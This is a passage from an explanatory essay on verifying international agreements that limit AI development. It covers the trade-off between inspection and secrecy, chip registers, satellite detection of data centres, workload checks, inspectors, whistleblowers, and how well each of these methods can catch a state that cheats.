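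Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Saddam later told American interrogators that he had also feared showing Iran how weak Iraq was. Because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, American analysts weren't reassured when they found no evidence of new ones. Finding no violations is only weak evidence of compliance if inspectors would probably have missed them.

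Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses, and France would not rely on arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could watch from outside.

These contests account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off is important. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases to test their theory, and their model includes missed violations but no false alarms. In a later book, Vaynman argues that upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible. States that expect to be deceived may then take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

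### Is AI too hard to inspect?

The trade-off may be especially severe for AI. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studied how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. Their chapter in Kreps and colleagues places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it looks much the same in civilian and military use and is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's other weapons, but one examining a leading AI model's code and training data might learn about many weapons and industries at once. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to fail.

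One proposal is a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware or keep them on isolated networks. Countries that wanted advanced military AI from a member would have to adopt the same standards. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year.

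Vaynman and Volpe's best precedent comes from rockets. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s, they were putting missiles in underground silos and keeping space launchers above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart. The two governments had made the technology easier to monitor, though for other reasons.

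A country building a secret weapon would leave out the cartel's watermark, so inspectors would still have to find the unmarked system. The cartel also would not stop a company from rushing a civilian model that could harm everyone. Vaynman and Volpe also say that the plan depends on cheating bringing only a small, brief advantage, and on the first country to reach AGI being unable to eliminate its rivals. It would therefore work best when countries have the least to fear from coming second.

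Another approach is to limit the size of all training runs. An inspector enforcing such a limit doesn't need to know whether a model will write advertisements or guide missiles. The largest runs need many thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

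Vaynman and Volpe doubt that AI has such choke points, because the Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive models despite American export controls. But DeepSeek's success shows only that the controls didn't keep China from competing. Inspectors might still be able to count the chips used in the largest training runs, which would be enough to enforce a limit on the size of those runs.

### Methods and their readiness

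Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, including a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Six, among them the Oxford report, call for both inspectors on site and a register of where chips are. The main methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
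| Chip counts and locations | who owns the chips and where they are | smuggled chips and old stocks | outside estimates, but no international register |
| Satellites and power use | large data centres | small or disguised sites, and what any site is computing | satellites work now; power records need local cooperation |
| Checks on declared workloads | whether known chips did the work their owner reported | hidden chips and well-faked records | mostly research and small pilots |
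| Inspectors and cameras | whether chips are present, running or switched off | sites nobody has found | long used for nuclear sites, but no treaty opens AI data centres to them |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | almost any violation | small, loyal or frightened teams | usable now, with uncertain results |

The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and the large data centres that Epoch AI has catalogued hold only 15% of the total.

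*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two ways to track where chips are. Inspectors can visit data centres, which is politically difficult, or chips can report their own position through tamper-proof devices. In 2025, Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions of these devices were at least two years away.

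Satellites can find a data centre by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of 2023, uses about 10 megawatts. Its cooling plants look unusually large for the building. A site a tenth as big can use the same coolers as a hospital, and one a hundredth as big fits in a shipping container. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. If a government tried to hide a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

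How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit it could break. Proposed bans on large training runs set limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. By a rough calculation, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would reach the lowest limit in three days and the highest in eight years. With 100,000 chips, it would reach even the highest limit in under ten months.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to learn what the chips are doing. They could repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on computers they trust and see whether the results match. Power meters could show whether the chips had done more work than their owner declared. To protect secrets, a sealed computer could analyse the evidence and report only whether the owner had passed. This would greatly ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off if both sides trusted the sealed computer.

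Technical checks on AI development can't yet give a rival much confidence. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that countries could probably get around them until there was substantial further research. A country might fake its records or hide a small training run within the margin of error of power readings. Security features inside the chips could reveal the most, but lone researchers with small budgets have broken similar features in other companies' products. Replacing four million H100s with safer chips would cost about $120 billion. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic, but a year later Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for monitoring known chips as unfinished.

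Checking that a chip is idle is much easier than checking what it is computing, and reveals fewer secrets, but the owner loses the use of the chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would put inspectors, cameras and sensors in declared data centres. If this monitoring could not show that the chips were doing permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. No government has accepted anything like this. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic check one company with its consent, a much smaller step than admitting a rival state's inspectors.

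People can reveal violations that machines fail to detect. Western governments learned the true size of the Soviet germ-weapons programme only when a director defected. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it is 76%. With a team of 30, the chance would be only 14%, and AI that can do engineers' work may make such small teams possible. Workers in a police state may also be too frightened to talk.

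A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at known sites but only 30% at hidden ones, it would build a hidden site. Adding independent methods helps, and Baker and colleagues think six largely separate layers are possible. Three independent checks that each catch half of all violations would together catch 88%. But if each also wrongly flagged 5% of honest countries, the three would flag 14%, so adding layers can also lead to more disputes.

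### Capability, conduct and intention

Chip counts and satellites mainly show what a rival could do, while inspectors and checks on workloads show what it is doing. No inspection can show what it intends, because a conditional racer that is happy to hold back and a committed racer that is waiting for a better moment look the same as long as both obey the rules.

Verification can make intentions matter less, however. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state doesn't need to trust its rival if it is sure to detect cheating immediately and respond. In the example with a shared risk of 10, each country would still like to be the only one racing. But it holds back if the chance of being caught in time is above one sixth, so its rival doesn't need to know what it would prefer.

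Verifying that a country has stayed within a limit may be safer than publishing its capabilities. In the models of Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals in a very decisive race cut corners when they discover that they are close. A report that confirms only compliance would reveal less about the gap between them. Verification can still reveal something about capability, though, because a register of chips also shows how much computing power each side has.

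Intentions matter again if a country can break a deal faster than its rival can respond. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb less than four years later. AI could allow much less warning. If a country expelled the inspectors and used a million H100s for one training run, it could reach 10²⁷ operations in about a month. Its rival would know at once that the deal was over and could start its own run, so the head start would be small if both had similar numbers of chips. A country with far fewer chips could not keep up, and might refuse the deal for that reason.

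Verification will also get harder over time, because better algorithms need less computing power to reach the same dangerous abilities. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power, until a forbidden training run could fit in a building that satellites can't identify. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can prevent violations indefinitely. They see it as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread.
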